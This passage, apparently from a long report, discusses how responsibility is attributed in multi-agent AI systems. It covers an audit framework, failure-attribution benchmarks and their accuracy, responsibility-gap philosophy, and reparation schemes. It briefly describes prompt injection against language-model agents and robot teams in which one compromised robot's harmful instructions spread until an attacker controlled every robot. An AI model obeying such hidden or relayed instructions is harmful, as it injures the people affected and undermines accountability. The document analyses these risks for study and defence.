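The record matters more for their second claim, that closing the gap would require the auditor to determine whether the agent's answer was correct. If the record contains only the bank statements and B's working, the auditor, whether human or software, has to estimate the income better than B did or get the figure from another source, such as her employer.

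The proof assumes only that compliant agents sometimes make mistakes. Audita's other guarantees depend on three more assumptions. Du and Chen claim to have measured the effect of violating each one, but they report a figure for only one.

The audit assumes that agents influence each other only through recorded messages. When this assumption fails, the audit can miss part of an agent's responsibility, as it did in the simulations with unrecorded coordination. A finding that an agent played no part is therefore less reliable when the record may be incomplete.

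Another assumption is that the auditor can rerun the incident exactly. When the auditor can only make a statistical estimate, Du and Chen report the suspected act as a cause only if removing it makes the harm less frequent by a chosen margin plus an allowance for chance. The allowance is 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n) for n runs with the act, n runs without it and an error rate of α. At an error rate of 5%, it is about 30 percentage points with 100 runs of each kind and about 9 with 1,000. The allowance makes it less likely that an agent is wrongly blamed, but an act that raised the risk of harm by 20 points would usually go unreported after 100 runs of each kind.

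The protection against framing depends most on the last assumption, that nobody steals a signing key. If a thief signed a discriminatory rejection with B's key, Audita would find B culpable.

An attacker may not need the key, because an agent built on a language model may follow a malicious instruction hidden in the text it reads. Audita protects an agent only while it complies. If somebody tricks B into rejecting an applicant because of her postcode, the breach is in B's own signed conduct, and the finding against B is correct under Audita's rules. Du and Chen cite experiments on teams of robots in which one compromised robot passed harmful instructions to the others. In the strongest cases, the others always obeyed, and the attacker controlled the whole team within three rounds of messages.

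## How accurately automated methods identify the responsible agents

The causal model of the housing case has only four events, so an investigator could easily write it by hand. Real incidents can leave logs of a hundred messages or more, and an investigator has to work out which ones contributed to the outcome. Researchers call the automation of this task failure attribution. They mostly want to help engineers debug their own systems, but a platform would need the same methods to penalise agents automatically.

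### Reading, training and replaying

The simplest method is to give the log to a language model, often called a judge, and ask it to name the responsible agent. A judge can be used on any log, but its only evidence is the text. If B's log gives "low income" as the reason for the rejection, the judge may well treat that as the real reason, even if it isn't.

Other researchers train a model to identify the responsible agent. Training requires many failures whose cause is known, which are scarce, so they create some by corrupting one step of a successful run and letting the run continue. If the run then fails, they know which step caused the failure. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) instead uses a statistical method from software debugging that ranks parts of a program by how much more often they appear in failed runs than in successful ones.

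Investigators can also replay a run with one step changed. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a system that changes individual steps in a failed run, reruns everything after them and looks for changes that make the run succeed. The system found such changes for a substantial share of failed runs in mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

Changing one step at a time amounts to the but-for test and has the same flaw. In the housing case, it would implicate P and clear both screening agents.

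### The Who&When benchmark

Most of this research evaluates methods on Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 logs of agent teams failing to answer questions that required tools such as a web browser. An algorithm assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a team of five agents designed by people, and have up to 130 steps.

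Three experts labelled each log with its "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The agent that made this mistake is treated as responsible for the failure. They spent 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15% to 30% of them, which they settled by discussion.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to identify the responsible agents in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that it judged to contain the mistake. The table averages the results over both kinds of log, with and without access to the correct answer to the question.

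| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The paper's best accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the step with the decisive error, but different methods achieved them. The method that read the whole log was the most accurate on agents but did worse than chance on steps. The best result for steps was less than three percentage points above chance. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive errors.

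Accuracy could easily be lower in a real dispute like the rejected applicant's. These failures were wrong answers to questions rather than value violations, the agents all belonged to one team, and no firm had money at stake or a reason to falsify the log.

The labels also name only one culprit for each failure. In the housing case, the earliest decisive error is P's instruction, so a method would have to name only P to get a perfect score. Under Audita's rules, however, B and C were culpable and P was merely involved. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity with a benchmark that keeps several experts' attributions of the same failure and their reasons.

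### Results published since

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small model on more than 2,000 failures. They produced some by corrupting successful runs. The others were real failures, for which a second language model that knew the correct answer proposed a correction at each step in turn until a rerun succeeded.

On Who&When, AgenTracer named the right agent in 64% to 70% of cases and the right step in 21% to 43%, depending on the kind of log and whether it was given the correct answer. It beat much larger models in most comparisons. But on the shorter logs, without the answer, DeepSeek-R1 was slightly better at naming agents and Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly better at finding steps.

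One example shows why it is hard to identify the step that caused a failure. A team of agents had to find the region where a company sold the most infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. The agent that searched the web fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the error became evident only at step 11. An untrained model attributed the failure to an agent whose code had crashed at step 6.

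Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, address this tendency to blame the visible symptom. Their method, SOAP, runs the log through a language model and uses the model's internal activity to give each step a suspicion score. It also estimates how heavily each later step draws on each earlier one, and adjusts the scores:

adjusted score = own score + γ × weighted average score of the later steps that draw on it

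Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose P's instruction looks harmless and scores 2, while the two rejections score 6 each and draw on the instruction. If γ is 0.8, the instruction's adjusted score is 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. Nothing later draws on the rejections, so their scores stay at 6 and the method identifies P as the responsible agent.

The next table shows how often several methods found the right step on Who&When without seeing the correct answer. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) introduces CHIEF, which uses a language model to build a causal graph from the log. In ErrorProbe, one component analyses the log and another verifies the diagnosis.

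| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 15.3% | 8.8% | Its developers |
| AgenTracer | 37.3% | 20.7% | Its developers |
| CHIEF with GPT-4o | 25.9% | 14.9% | SOAP's developers |
| ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | 38.6% | 21.8% | SOAP's developers |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | Its developers |

Accuracy has clearly risen since 2025, but the ranking of the methods is less certain. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the logs, about 63 short ones and 29 long ones, so a score of 34.5% on the long logs means an average of ten correct. They also used labelled logs from the same benchmark to choose SOAP's settings. Developers may put less effort into tuning a competitor's method than their own. For example, CHIEF's score on the longer logs fell to 3.4% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with a smaller model.

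*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its method outperformed the strongest competitor in its own tests by 5.65 percentage points on the shorter logs and 9.19 on the longer ones. The method and SOAP both date from October 2026, which is too recent for independent replication.

The strongest models now available are well ahead of GPT-4o and the small models in these tests and may do better, but the evidence that larger models are more accurate is weak. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) tested a range of models on finding the failing step in Who&When, and accuracy did not rise consistently with size. On the longer logs, closed commercial models were only modestly more accurate than much smaller open ones.

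### Audita's tests on arithmetic problems

Du and Chen built a pipeline of language models to test whether a method could recover each agent's degree of responsibility, rather than just name one agent. The pipeline solves school arithmetic problems. A planner sets out the task, three solvers work on it in parallel, an aggregator combines their answers by a declared rule, and a verifier checks the result. Du and Chen injected faults modelled on common failures of such systems and confirmed the causes by replaying runs.

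They ran three sets of 480 problems. Responsibility error is the distance between the reported and true degrees, so 0 is a perfect score.

| Method | Responsibility error | Spread across the three sets |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 0.589 | ± 0.017 |
| Replay with one step changed | 0.408 | ± 0.020 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | ± 0.042 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | ± 0.020 |
| Audita with the correct answer | 0.170 | ± 0.035 |
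| Audita, deployable version | 0.159 | ± 0.030 |

The replay method follows *CausalFlow* and Jaineet Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which tested its estimates on synthetic failures with known causes. The deployable version of Audita runs without access to the correct answer and checks each agent only against its registered duties.

Audita did slightly better without the correct answer because the version given the answer counts an honest mistake as a breach, while Du and Chen's "true" degrees do not.

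Audita's advantage comes entirely from its duties, since without them it did no better than replay with one step changed. The true degrees of responsibility rely on the same duties, which the Shapley value ignores, so the test partly measures whether a method shares Du and Chen's definition of responsibility. Audita's lead over the Shapley value is also fairly small for three sets of problems, and it reversed with the smallest of the three language models they tried, where the Shapley value had an error of 0.041 and Audita 0.111.

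Du and Chen report that a solver and the aggregator jointly caused 95% to 98% of the harmful incidents, meaning those with a wrong final answer, although they had expected joint causes to be rare. Their counts are 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41, so the range should start at 91%. Either way, a method that names only one agent misses a joint cause in nearly every harmful incident.

The pipeline's design explains much of this result. Every answer passes through an aggregator that has a duty to combine the answers properly, so the aggregator is a joint cause of almost any failure that proper aggregation would have prevented. Systems without such a checkpoint may have far fewer joint causes. Du and Chen found a hint of the same pattern in Who&When. In 58.7% of the logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role, other than the labelled culprit, stayed silent through the decisive error. But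 silence isn't necessarily a breach, since the agent may have had no duty to speak or no way of noticing the mistake.

### Incidents with no culprit

A method fit for issuing penalties must be able to conclude that no agent is to blame. Du and Chen tested this with 300 simulated factory accidents in which an outside event caused the harm and no agent contributed. Model judges named a culprit in every run, whichever way they read the log, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. A statistical detector that picks out the most unusual message also blamed an agent every time, whereas Audita never did.

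Audita had an easier task than the judges because it had a record of what each command did in the simulated factory. If no command contributed to the harm, its rules assign no blame. The judges' failure is more informative, though Du and Chen used open models from 2024, and newer ones may answer "NONE" more often. Han's model likewise tended to give definite verdicts when the decisive records were missing.

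Judges were also often wrong when the responsible agent's fault was a failure to act. In another 74 simulated incidents, a machine started and struck a worker because a supervisor had failed to order a halt. Every command the agents issued was permitted. Replaying each incident with one step changed always attributed the fault to the innocent agent that had moved the machine. Model judges chose an innocent agent in 67% to 100% of runs, unless Du and Chen included the silent supervisor in the list of candidates. An investigator would probably get a similar result in the version of the housing case with a monitor, M, if they listed only the agents that had sent messages.

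Audita recovered the degrees exactly on the main structures in Du and Chen's simulated benchmark, including redundant causes, preempted commands and omissions. The model judges had average errors between 0.30 and 0.34, and replay with one step changed had an average error of 0.43. Du and Chen wrote the program that computes the true degrees separately from Audita, which guards against coding errors. But both programs apply the same definitions to a world in which every relevant fact is available, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how well Audita would perform on a real incident.

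### Logs that nobody can replay

In many disputes, only a finished log will be available, because the models may have changed since the incident or a firm may refuse to let outsiders run its agent. Who&When also contains only finished logs, so Du and Chen used it to test a version of Audita that only reads the log text.

| Method, all with the same language model | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
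| Judge, whole log at once | 41.3% | 25.5% |
| Judge, one step at a time | 51.1% | 30.4% |
| Judge, repeated halving | 41.8% | 33.7% |
| Audita, reading only | 40.8% | 32.1% |

Audita lost its advantage, ranking last of the four methods at identifying agents and second at identifying steps. Du and Chen describe this performance as comparable. Audita's results on arithmetic problems therefore cannot support a claim about an incident that nobody can rerun.

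Reading one step at a time was the best way for these judges to identify the responsible agents, but the worst when Zhang, Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o. A platform that chose its method from one published ranking could find the order reversed with its own model.

### Asking about one decision at a time

One action can have several explanations, depending on what the investigator wants to know. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from a question about a particular action. In its example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks which policy allowed the cancellation, the answer is a rule in the agent's instructions, but if the auditor asks where the agent got the reservation number, the answer is the customer's message.

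The system returns a source and the later steps that carried its content to the action. To find them, small language models compare the action with an alternative that leaves out the disputed element, and measure which parts of the history most affect the choice between the two. If three such models disagree about the source, another language model picks one from their leading candidates.

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about policies, the origin of details, the spread of errors and unsafe behaviour. On 1,041 questions set aside for testing, their system found the right source 64.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the strongest commercial model they tried. These are the developers' own results. A program wrote the benchmark's labels and people checked them. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of a shared sample.

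This approach suits an investigator who wants to question the firms, but finding a source doesn't establish who is responsible. A correct trace of why B rejected the applicant leads to P's instruction, while a correct trace of where B got the postcode leads to the applicant, who wrote it on her form. Liu and colleagues limit their traces to the visible history, which they distinguish from what caused the model's decision internally. A trace also doesn't show whether anyone breached a duty or whether the outcome would have been different without their involvement.

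### Whether the scores would justify a penalty

Suppose a platform fines the principal of whichever agent a model judge names. Of 1,000 incidents, 800 have exactly one culpable agent and 200 have none. The judge always names an agent, and it names the right one in 53.5% of the incidents that have a culprit, which matches the best result of Zhang, Yin and colleagues.

- Culpable agents accused: 800 × 0.535 = 428
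- Innocent agents accused where another agent was culpable: 800 − 428 = 372
- Innocent agents accused where nobody was culpable: 200
- Innocent agents accused in total: 372 + 200 = 572

More than half of the fines would fall on the wrong party. With AgenTracer's best score of 69.6%, the platform would still accuse about 443 innocent agents. Even a method that always found the culprit when there was one would accuse 200, unless it could decline to name anyone. The 200 incidents with no culprit are an assumption, since nobody has measured how often this happens in practice. If every incident had a culprit, the judge would accuse 465 innocent agents.

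Some of the agents in the "innocent" group would have made smaller mistakes, since the Who&When labels mark only the decisive mistake. But the example also assumes a single culprit per incident, which favors the judge. If two agents were culpable in each of the 800 incidents, the judge would miss at least 800 culpable agents, because it names only one per incident.

A second check would reduce wrongful fines. Suppose the platform replays every incident before issuing a fine, and the replay confirms 90% of correct accusations and dismisses 90% of false ones. The platform would then fine about 385 culpable agents and 57 innocent ones, so roughly one fine in eight would still be wrong. The 90% is hypothetical, and the check would work only where the platform could rerun the agents involved.

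Findings of culpability also depend on the standard of duty. Changing only that standard altered the finding in 69.8% of Du and Chen's cases. More accurate attribution does not determine which standard applies, so the participants have to agree on one before an incident. Who&When has no such standard, so its scores measure how often a method finds the labelled mistake, which may not breach any duty.

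None of these methods is accurate enough to justify an automatic penalty, but they can help with repair. Zhang, Yin and colleagues found that their judges could identify the agent that failed most often across many logs, even though individual verdicts were unreliable. AgenTracer's developers report that its feedback improved the performance of other multi-agent systems by 4.8% to 14.2%. In Du and Chen's simulations, one fix based on Audita's verdict prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as a random fix.

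Penalizing an innocent firm loses it money and perhaps its reputation, which is more serious than an engineer spending an afternoon on a false lead. A platform could reasonably use the same scores to decide which firm to question first, as long as any penalty depended on the firm's answers and on evidence it could challenge.

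## Whether someone is always responsible

Some philosophers argue that automated agents will increasingly cause harm for which nobody is to blame, which they call a responsibility gap. If they are right, the rejected applicant could have complete records, the name of every principal and an exact causal model, and still have nobody to blame.

### The argument for a gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

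1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. When automated agents act together, there may be no person who had such knowledge of the joint outcome, or such control over it.
3. The agents themselves are not fit subjects of blame.
4. In such cases, therefore, it is not fair to blame anyone.

The first premise is fairly standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists knowledge and a causal connection, usually with some control, among the conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share.

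Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the classic argument that people often lack this knowledge and control. Traditionally, he observes, responsibility for a machine depends on its operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. In one of his examples, an adaptive lift system keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The system had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building, so the manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent the delay.

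A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors, which Matthias regards as a condition of learning rather than a flaw in the product. The delay therefore need not mean the system was badly engineered. Matthias also thinks society cannot realistically give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

Nissenbaum (1996), in *Accountability in a computerized society*, had already identified the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes and which does not depend on learning. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which she co-wrote, lists it among the four barriers to accountability that she saw in societies that rely on computers. The argument for a gap is strongest when it combines this problem with the difficulty that comes from learning. Each firm may be unable to predict its own agent, and even if it could do so perfectly, it might still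 not know what the other firms' agents will do.

Later writers, not Matthias, supplied the premise that machines are unfit for blame, mostly in debates about autonomous weapons. They point out that a program such as B does not suffer or feel shame at a verdict against it, so punishing it achieves nothing.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term "responsibility gap" for at least four different problems.

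| Form of responsibility | What it involves | How it could fail in the housing case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Blame for wrongdoing, based on intention, knowledge or control | No manager knew that the postcodes tracked ethnicity |
| Moral accountability | People explaining their reasons and actions to one another | B's firm cannot explain why B rejected the applicant |
| Public accountability | Public bodies explaining their actions to a public forum | A council lets its flats through P and cannot explain the rejections |
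| Active responsibility | People recognising and meeting their duty to prevent harm | B's engineers think fairness is the landlord's concern |

The argument above concerns only culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that learning machines worsen the culpability gap but did not create it, since bureaucracies and corporations can also cause harm for which every individual has a good excuse. They still take the gap seriously, because people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, and victims are less likely to receive compensation.

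### Deploying something unpredictable

One objection is that ignorance can itself be a fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a military commander who deploys a system knowing that it is unpredictable, and the system then unlawfully kills civilians. The commander could not have predicted those deaths but can fairly be blamed for deciding to use the system. They say the same of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

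Matthias partly anticipates this. He accepts that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling the system without properly warning of its dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for the executive's delay. The distinction affects how much blame is fair. If B's firm never tested B for discrimination, it was at fault before the applicant applied, and her loss is the kind of harm that makes such testing necessary. If the firm tested B thoroughly, warned its customers and monitored the results, it took a risk but was not careless.

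Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's defence of such risk-taking. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for automated systems, provided that the risk, both overall and to each person, is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they reply that it is still unclear what counts as reasonable care with these systems, so the comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question. They also do not want technical experts alone to set the standard, since experts may honestly believe they did enough when a court or the public would disagree.

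Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, also defends a more optimistic view of autonomous systems against the pessimists. The point about knowing deployment removes many apparent gaps, especially where one firm knew that its own agent was unpredictable. It is less effective where each agent behaves exactly as its firm expected and the harm comes from the agents' combined behaviour.

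### Blaming agents and organisations

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include new technological entities. On this view, it might make sense to hold B itself responsible, perhaps by demanding reasons from it and correcting it. This would not help the applicant much, because B could not pay her.

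Organisations are better candidates for responsibility than B because, although a company has no more feelings than B, it can own money, explain its decisions and change its procedures. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) cites the philosopher Christian List among those who discuss cases in which a group is responsible for an outcome although no individual member is. Suppose three departments at B's firm each reasonably believed that another had tested B for discrimination. Every employee might have an excuse, but the firm would still have failed to test B.

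This solution works less well for the firms behind P, B and C, which have no common funds and no joint procedure for making decisions. One formal definition does not require an organisation and assigns responsibility to the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by coordinating. If B and C had each arrived at the postcode rule independently, that group would be B and C. But Jiang and Naumov warn that group responsibility can create a "circle of blame", in which members blame each other, as the firms behind B and C already do.

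### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers harm that results from acts that are each morally neutral. He drops the requirement of knowledge and intention and starts instead from the condition of those affected. He proposes to identify the harm, find the network of agents that caused it, and treat each agent as fully responsible unless it can show that it was not involved. The agents then change their behaviour, and the process repeats until the outcome is acceptable. The idea comes from the training of neural networks, in which an error in the output leads to adjustments throughout the network.

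Floridi illustrates the default, and an exception to it, with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law allows at most two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948, the court ruled that when a third joins them, all three are entirely responsible, because each can easily fix the situation. The law also allowed at most three boats to moor side by side on a certain river. In 1931, the court ruled that when a fourth joined them, only the fourth was responsible, because the other three would have found it much harder to move.

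The usual objection is that holding people responsible for something they did not intend is unfair. Floridi concedes that this is sometimes true and calls such cases tragic. In other cases, he argues that people have advance notice, so cyclists who know the rule can avoid joining a pair or tell a third rider to drop back. He also admits that the rule may put more pressure on cautious people, since a reckless third cyclist can force one of the original pair to leave. One of his remedies is to make responsibility proportional to each agent's ability to avoid the outcome.

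Floridi is not entirely consistent about what this responsibility involves. He describes agents who cause such harm as blameable, but later writes that the purpose is to prevent harm rather than to blame or punish. If prevention is the purpose, his proposal is compatible with the claim that nobody can fairly be blamed, because it gives the agents a duty to put things right whether or not they are at fault.

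### Violations in which every agent complied

The views differ most when nobody has breached a norm. Suppose P, B and C vote on whether to adopt a new screening rule. Their firms have agreed that any rule must be accurate, fair and respectful of privacy, that a majority vote decides whether it meets each requirement, and that it takes effect if it passes all three votes.

| | Accurate? | Fair? | Respects privacy? | Agent's own verdict |
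|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Adopt** |

The procedure adopts a rule that all three agents would reject. This is called the discursive dilemma, and Jiang and Naumov describe the same pattern in the choice of a job candidate. Suppose the rule turns out to discriminate. B can point out that it voted against the rule on fairness. P and C misjudged the rule's fairness, but they voted honestly and did not want it adopted either.

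Each question passed by two votes to one, so any of the three agents could have blocked the rule, and so prevented the violation, by changing one of its "yes" votes to "no". But it would have had to misreport its judgement. B, for example, could have stopped a rule it considered unfair by calling it inaccurate. Jiang and Naumov use a stricter test, which is common in recent research on artificial intelligence. An agent is responsible for a violation only if it had a strategy that would have prevented the violation whatever the others did. No agent had such a strategy, because the other two could always outvote it, so nobody is responsible under this test.

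Jiang and Naumov also report a result by Braham and van Hees, who use a weaker test in similar settings. An agent fails this test if it does not take the action most effective in preventing the outcome. Even under this test, a procedure avoids both gaps and what they call "fragmentation" of responsibility (roughly, different people answering for different parts of the result) only if one participant dictates the decision. Three independent firms would hardly accept that. They could instead hold a single vote on the whole rule, which would fail by three votes to none. But they would then reject a rule that, according to their own majorities, meets every requirement, and they could not give a consistent reason for it.

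A violation can also be spread so thinly that no single decision reveals it. Suppose the firms apply the limit of two percentage points between ethnic groups' acceptance rates both to each screening agent and to the process as a whole. B and C each accept 90% of one group and 88.2% of the other, and every rejection has a permitted reason. Each agent's gap is 1.8 points, so both comply. But applicants have to pass both screenings. If C accepts the same percentages of those who have already passed B, the overall rates are:

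- First group: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81.0%
- Second group: 0.882 × 0.882 = 77.8%

The overall gap of 3.2 points violates the agreed value, although neither agent has breached its norm. Among 100 applicants from each group, the gap is about three people, which could easily be due to chance. Among 10,000 from each group, 321 fewer people from the second group are accepted.

If blame requires knowledge, B's and C's firms may both have an excuse at first. The people who wrote the norms have a weaker excuse, because a short calculation would have shown them that two permitted gaps can add up to a forbidden one. Similarly, *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* faults society rather than Jean Valjean, the hero of *Les Misérables*, because society left him with only unethical options. If the three firms wrote the norms together, however, the fault again belongs to a group that is not an organisation.

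Once the firms have seen the overall figures, any firm that carries on as before can also no longer claim ignorance. This kind of gap in responsibility may therefore last only until somebody adds up the results, which is a good reason to require regular checks of overall outcomes as well as of each agent.

Floridi's approach would make both firms responsible from the start, which seems reasonable here. The firms resemble the cyclists more than the boats, because either could easily correct the problem. If B or C accepted 90% of both groups, the overall gap would fall to 1.6 points.

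### Responsibility for the gap itself

Another response is to accept that nobody is responsible for the violation and ask who is responsible for that fact. Suppose again that B and C independently adopt the postcode rule, and that they decide at the same time. Neither can guarantee that the applicant gets the flat, so the strict test leaves a gap. Jiang and Naumov give the example of two factories that each hold 20 kilograms of a pollutant, beside a river where 15 kilograms would kill the fish. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, consider three factories and conclude that simultaneous decisions are probably the worst arrangement for enforcing individual responsibility.

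Making the decisions in sequence reduces the gap. Suppose B decides first and C sees the result.

| B | C | Does she get the flat? | Responsible for the loss | Responsible for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | Accepts | Yes | – | – |
| Accepts | Rejects | No | C | – |
| Rejects | Accepts | No | Nobody | B |
| Rejects | Rejects | No | Nobody | B |

When B rejects her, C can no longer save the flat. B could not have guaranteed saving it either, since C might still have rejected her. But by accepting her, B could have ensured that C would be responsible for any loss. Jiang and Naumov therefore call B second-order responsible. They compare this to a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but otherwise the chair is responsible for there being no one to hold responsible.

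With three agents, there can be a second-order gap, for which the first agent has third-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that if n agents each act once, in sequence, someone is always responsible at order n or lower, provided that some combination of acts would have avoided the violation. An earlier result by Shi, applied to the same setting, guarantees this only at order 2ⁿ − 1 or lower. For ten agents, the limit is 10 under Jiang and Naumov's result and 1,023 under Shi's.

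The proof works backwards from the last agent, using a combination of acts that avoids the violation. If everyone except the last agent has followed this combination, the last agent can still prevent the violation and is responsible if it occurs. If everyone except the last two agents has followed it, the second-to-last agent can prevent a gap by following it too, because then either no violation occurs or the last agent is responsible. If the second-to-last agent does not follow it and there is a gap, that agent is second-order responsible. Each further step back adds at most one order of responsibility.

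Their other main result is that checking a system in advance is hard. A designer may want to know whether responsibility up to some order d covers every possible violation. For d = 1, this means that for every combination of acts that leads to a violation, some agent had an alternative that would have prevented it whatever later agents did. This condition has three alternating quantifiers ("every", "some", "every"), and each further order adds two more. The problem is Π₂d₊₁-complete. No known method solves such problems efficiently in general, so designers of large systems cannot count on being able to check.

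The theorem guarantees that someone is responsible in a formal sense, but not that they did anything wrong. In the acceptance-rate example, suppose C sees B's figures before it sets its own. C could keep the overall gap within the limit by treating both groups equally, but B could not ensure this because it acted first. C alone would then be responsible for the violation, even though its acceptance rates were identical to B's. The result is more useful for designing systems than for assigning blame. Jiang and Naumov note that a "give way" sign, for example, settles in advance which driver has to prevent a collision. But the theorem covers agents that each act once in a fixed order, while real agents often act repeatedly and at the same time.

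### What a gap would leave intact

Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, and he concludes that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine can be neither blamed nor held liable for its behaviour. But someone can be liable without being to blame. Blame and punishment condemn a person's conduct, so they depend on what the person knew and controlled. Explaining what happened, changing the screening rules and paying the applicant 12,000 euros do not require condemning anybody.

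One of Matthias's own examples supports this separation. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, where signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost, as it does elsewhere through taxes and insurance. Somebody therefore pays even when nobody is at fault, which leaves the question of who should pay.

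Making the participants pay can seem unfair to the careful ones. Suppose B's firm spent months testing its agent, C's firm did no testing, and each has to pay the applicant 6,000 euros. B's firm could reasonably object that its testing did not reduce what it owes.

The reply is that excusing the firms leaves the loss with the applicant, who had even less ability to prevent it and earned nothing from the screening. A firm that knows the rule in advance can include the cost in its prices, insure against it or decline to take part. Careful testing still benefits the firm, because it reduces how often the firm has to compensate anyone. This reply is convincing for firms that profit from screening and can change how they do it, but much weaker for the operator of a messaging agent that merely passed on the list of postcodes. Each participant's share of the compensation should therefore depend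 on how easily it could have prevented the harm, and C's firm could face a separate penalty for its carelessness. A common fund could spread the cost further.

Compensation does not replace the other forms of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that schemes that pay victims without finding fault can draw attention away from who was responsible and how to prevent the next case. A rich company may absorb the payments and be influenced more by public criticism. The firms should therefore have to explain themselves even when they pay without dispute.

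Repair is hardest to arrange when nobody can identify the victims. In the example of the acceptance rates, 2,221 of the 10,000 applicants in the second group were rejected, and 321 of them would have been accepted if the rates had been equal, but nobody can tell which ones. If losing a flat cost each of the 321 applicants 12,000 euros, their total loss is about 3.85 million euros. Dividing that equally among all 2,221 would give each about 1,734 euros, which is too little for the 321 and a windfall for the other 1,900.

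## Sanctions and reparation inside an agent system

A court could order somebody to pay the rejected applicant, but a listings site could also settle her claim itself, under rules that every firm accepts when it joins. Under such rules, the site could prevent violations by blocking any rejection that depends on a postcode, sanction B's firm by fining it 5,000 euros and keeping the money, or provide reparation by making the firms pay the applicant 12,000 euros. It could do any of these without the others, and the fine alone would leave her no better off.

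The preprint *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain-based economy for agents with different owners. It relies mostly on prevention and sanctions. Before a contract between agents takes effect, software checks it against fixed limits, such as its budget, and rejects it if it breaks them. For other misconduct, an agent's owner can forfeit a deposit. The forfeited money pays for governance rewards, insurance and transaction costs, so a victim benefits only if the insurance covers her loss.

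### Forms of reparation

The right form of reparation depends on what the victim has lost.

| Form | A lost sum | A leaked secret | An unfair refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution: giving back what was lost | Return the money | Rarely possible, though recipients can delete their copies | Offer her the flat, if it is still free |
| Compensation: paying for the loss | Pay interest and costs | Pay for the damage the leak causes | Pay her 12,000 euros |
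| Correction of records | Reverse the false entry | Little use if the secret was true | Delete "low income" wherever it has spread |
| Reinstatement: restoring a status or a right | Unfreeze her account | Replace leaked passwords | Put her first in line for a similar flat |
| Guarantee against repetition | Require approval for large payments | Stop sending names to other firms | Stop using postcodes and check acceptance rates |

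Restitution can almost fully repair a loss of money, because any euro can replace another, but it does almost nothing for a leaked secret. Reid and colleagues point out that once data has reached another organisation, the sender cannot undo the transfer or control what the recipient's agent does with the data. They therefore put more weight on prevention. For example, an agent can work with placeholders instead of names and birth dates, while separate software fills in the real values that a particular recipient is allowed to see. They also want the participants to agree in advance on a joint response to leaks.

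An unfair refusal usually calls for more than one remedy. If another tenant has already moved in, giving the applicant the flat would create a second victim, so she needs money instead. But money for one flat doesn't help much if B has passed the reason "low income" to other screening agents, which may then reject her elsewhere. The site should therefore correct the record even if she has been paid in full.

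### Repairing wrongful distrust

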